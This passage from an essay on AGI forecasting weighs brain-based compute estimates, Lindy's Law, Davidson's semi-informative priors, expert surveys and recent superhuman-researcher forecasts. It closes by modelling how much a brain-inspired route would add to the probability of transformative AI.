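Christiano was most skeptical of the brain estimate. To reach 10^20 or 10^21 FLOP/s, each signal across a synapse must count as roughly a million to ten million operations, whereas Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100. Christiano argued that small networks contradicted this estimate. It implied that matching the human visual cortex should have taken millions of times more computation than anyone had used, yet machines equaled people on many visual tasks that researchers could score. Robot controllers with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons seemed about as competent as insects, although the estimate implied they should be less competent than a nematode. Self-driving cars used about 10^14 FLOP/s, while a human driver surely uses more than 1% of the brain, which on this estimate comes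 to at least 10^18 FLOP/s.

Sanders put the figure nearer one million operations than ten million, and said he did not believe that engineers had to simulate neurons precisely. He said that the wide range around the brain estimate allowed for cheap AGI. The same method would have given a range of 10^14 to 10^23 FLOP/s for driving, and self-driving cars had turned out to use an amount at the bottom of it. But the cars coped badly with unfamiliar cities, odd signs and heavy snow, so he suspected that driving as flexibly as a person might take much more computation.

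Christiano has the better case here, because a range that spans nine orders of magnitude is very hard to contradict. But accepting his point has a limited effect on the overall probability. Sanders thought that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% probability of cheap running costs. That raises the overall probability to at most 0.9%. Even if cheap running costs were certain, it would be only 2.5%.

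The step about learning speed rests on a different fact about people, that they need years of practice with feedback to learn many skills. Sanders argued that the slow part was the cycle of putting a system to work, collecting data and training it again, rather than the training run itself. A car company can't drive every mile in simulation, and he couldn't picture a program becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practicing on thousands of children at once. Christiano replied that a person can learn to do research in about twenty years, so a machine that learned as well as a person but ran ten times faster would need two, even without parallel copies. If the step assumes human-like learning, his reply seems right for research and most office work. It is less convincing for jobs in which the learner has to wait for outside events, such as running a company through a recession.

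Christiano's broadest objection was to how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten events. The chance that five independent scores add up to more than their average total is one half, but the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32. Christiano thought that they had calculated something like the second number when they needed the first. Sanders answered that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, each of which assumed that the earlier events had happened. That is the right way to calculate the chance that all ten happen, but it doesn't address the objection that transformative AI may not need all ten. A very efficient algorithm could make a massive increase in chip production unnecessary, and a very capable AI could get by with mediocre robots. Sanders did say that their figure for chip production averaged over a wide range of computing needs, which partly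 addresses this objection.

Another commenter pointed out that the list included events that could set back progress toward AGI but none that could speed it up. He suggested three: an international race to AGI, an expensive early AGI that supplies the missing breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in the field. If each had a 5% chance of making up for earlier failures, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders, who co-wrote the essay with "<1% likely" in its title, conceded that it hadn't given those scenarios a probability of their own, and that doing so was very reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

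Sanders also gave a rough guess of 3% by 2053, and the essay gives 41% by 2100. He thought it much more likely that AGI too expensive or too uneven to meet the contest's definition would exist by 2043. He doesn't seem to have published a revised figure since.

### An absurd amount of computation

A third commenter in the discussion defended the view that researchers already had the algorithms. He imagined using 10^50 FLOP to train one network to predict all the data people have ever stored while learning to play every computer game, then having it practice the tasks of interest. He gave this plan about an 80% chance of producing AGI with the methods of 2023 and 50% with those of 2013. Sanders put the chance of the plan working on the first try at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent.

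The commenter cited the brain only loosely. People seem to become intelligent by having large brains, learning to predict what they sense, and pursuing goals, and his plan has the same ingredients. Nobody can test the plan, because it would use 10^50 FLOP, which is about a billion times Cotra's evolution anchor and about 10^23 times the estimated size of the largest training run in late 2026. He knew that hardware on this scale was physically impossible. His claim is useful for separating the belief that existing algorithms would work with enough computation from the belief that they will lead to transformative AI. A person can be sure of the first and still think that transformative AI needs a better algorithm, because nobody will ever have that much computation.

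### How long the next idea might take

If people need a better algorithm to build transformative AI, the hardest thing to estimate is when they will find it. Byrnes says it will probably take 5 to 25 years from 2025, but he doesn't derive this range from a model. He is confident that such an algorithm exists because the brain uses one, but that isn't evidence of when people will find it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander addresses people who think that language models will never become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far away. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years should last about T more. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects another advance of that size in nine years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so he expects an advance as big as deep learning in sixteen.

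The usual form of the rule says that after T years of waiting, the probability that the wait will end within another t years is t/(T + t). This equals one half when t = T and one quarter when t = T/3. Alexander uses the latter to get a 25% chance that the smaller advance will come within three years and a 25% chance that the larger will come within about five. He treats his medians as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI now helps them. He also expects little delay after the discovery, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger models, and the hardware for that now exists.

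Alexander's estimates fit his opponents' premise well, since both medians fall inside Byrnes's range. But they depend on which past advance he measures from, and nobody knows yet whether the missing idea is as big as the transformer, deep learning, or the neural network itself. By the same rule, an idea as big as the neural network would take about seventy years. A new paradigm might also fall short of AGI, as all the previous ones have. The brain plays a small part in his argument. Because it is a neural network, he expects AGI to be one too, and he thinks deep learning is a reasonable way to get a computer to do what the brain's learning does.

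Tom Davidson used a more careful version of the same idea five years earlier, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much time, labor and computation the field has used and that it hasn't produced AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* contrasts this approach with Cotra's biological anchors.

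Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced AGI. He first tries Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts an event from its past record alone and gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But the rule assumes that the field had a 50% chance of success in its first year, which is absurd. After comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, he prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. The chance of success in the next year after n failures is then 1/(300 + n). This had fallen only to 1 in 364 by the end of 2020, which gives a total chance of about 4% over the sixteen years to 2036.

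Counting researchers' work instead of calendar years raises the estimate to 8%, because the number of researchers was growing quickly. Counting computation raises it to 15%. In the computation estimate, Davidson gives half the weight to the possibility that the serious attempt began only when people could afford enough computation to run a human brain. This is the only place where the brain affects his result. His overall estimate is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

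Davidson's method deliberately ignores how close researchers seem to be to AGI, and it has now lost most of its value as a result. In the calendar-year version, six more years without AGI have lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to under 3%, even though in those years AI went from writing passable paragraphs to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson offered the number as a starting point for people to adjust. He still makes one good point, which is that seventy years of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far off, unless a person had already expected it to take centuries.

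### Forecasts from the past year

Most people who answer surveys about AI probably don't reason from the brain at all. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in the 2022 survey. For every occupation becoming fully automatable, the median was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists are overrepresented. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. Yet respondents to the same survey gave about a 25% chance that machines would do every task, which would have to include AI research, by the early 2030s.

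Experts also disagree with one another. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Claude and Alpöge's proof came the next year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports newer forecasts for software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median expert expects AI to succeed at 80% of these tasks by 2030. Superforecasters, who have predicted well in the past, expect it by 2028, and the public by 2037.

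The most dramatic recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its whole research staff than give up the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

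Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They then extended several recent trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and the quality of AI's research judgment. Most of these projections reached the level of a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

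These methods agree partly because they start from overlapping evidence, much of it from one company over a few months. Outsiders can't check the most important part of it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

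The group's dates have also moved a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that in December 2025 the group had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. A few months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030 until METR's report and is now 2027. Large revisions are reasonable when the evidence is surprising, but they suggest that new evidence could move the dates by years again.

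In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. He also reports that Christiano has called for a pause and now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

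In 2023 Christiano and Sanders agreed that they disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders pointed out that OpenAI then had about 400 employees. If AI did half their work, they could do the work of 800, which he thought would be useful but not path-breaking, since they would soon run short of computers for their experiments. If METR is roughly right, AI has already had a larger effect than that on the overall pace of development at one company, and the evidence so far favors Christiano.

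| Forecaster and date made | Event | Probability or date | Role of the brain | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI at human cost | 8% by 2036 | Affects when the computation count starts | Open, but takes no account of progress since |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 | Sets the expected running cost | Open; AI has sped up research more than Sanders expected |
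| Forum commenter, 2023 | AGI from 2023 methods with 10^50 FLOP | About 80% | A loose precedent for the training plan | Impossible to test |
| Grace's survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better or more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | None in the question | Open; most newer forecasts are earlier |
| Byrnes, 2025 | The next paradigm of AI | Probably 5 to 25 years | The main reason to expect it | Open; no such system yet |
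| Astral Codex Ten, May 2026 | An advance as big as the transformer, or as deep learning | 50% within 9 or 16 years | A reason to expect neural networks | Too early to judge |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 50% by 2030 | None in the question | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | None in the main methods | Too early; their August model had missed the speed-up |

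The third column of numbers covers events so different that the numbers should not be averaged. The forecasters with the nearest dates rely least on the brain, because they expect today's methods to be enough or to produce whatever is missing.

### How much a second route adds

Brain-inspired algorithms can still change a forecast by adding a route to transformative AI. How much they add depends on how likely the other routes are, as a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

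Suppose there is a 70% chance that human intelligence has a simple core. If it does, there is a 30% chance that people find it by some chosen date, and if they find it, an 80% chance that they can afford to run it. Multiplying these gives the brain route about a 17% chance of success.

Suppose that ordinary machine learning has a 60% chance of producing transformative AI by the same date, and that the two routes are independent. The brain route then matters only in the 40% of cases where ordinary machine learning fails, so it adds 0.4 × 0.168, or about 7 percentage points, for a total of 67%. For a skeptic who gives ordinary machine learning only 5%, it adds 0.95 × 0.168, or about 16 points, for a total of 21%. The brain route can therefore supply most of one person's probability and little of another's, even if they agree completely about the cortex. Someone as pessimistic about running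 costs as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would replace the 0.8 with 0.16, and the brain route's probability would fall to about 3%.

The routes are probably not independent. Wars, chip shortages and regulation could block both. AI could also find the brain's algorithm, but if it must already be transformative to do so, the brain route adds nothing in those cases. Suppose the chance of finding the algorithm is 0.45 when ordinary machine learning succeeds and 0.075 when it fails. The average is still 0.3, but the brain route now adds less than 2 percentage points to the 60%.

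Language models might instead stall short of being transformative and still be very good research assistants. If they doubled the chance of finding the brain's algorithm in the cases where they fell short, from 0.3 to 0.6, the brain route would add about 13 percentage points instead of 7. A stall would also free money and researchers for other approaches. To estimate what the brain route adds, a forecaster therefore needs the chance of finding the algorithm if language models fall short, and none of these forecasts gives that number.
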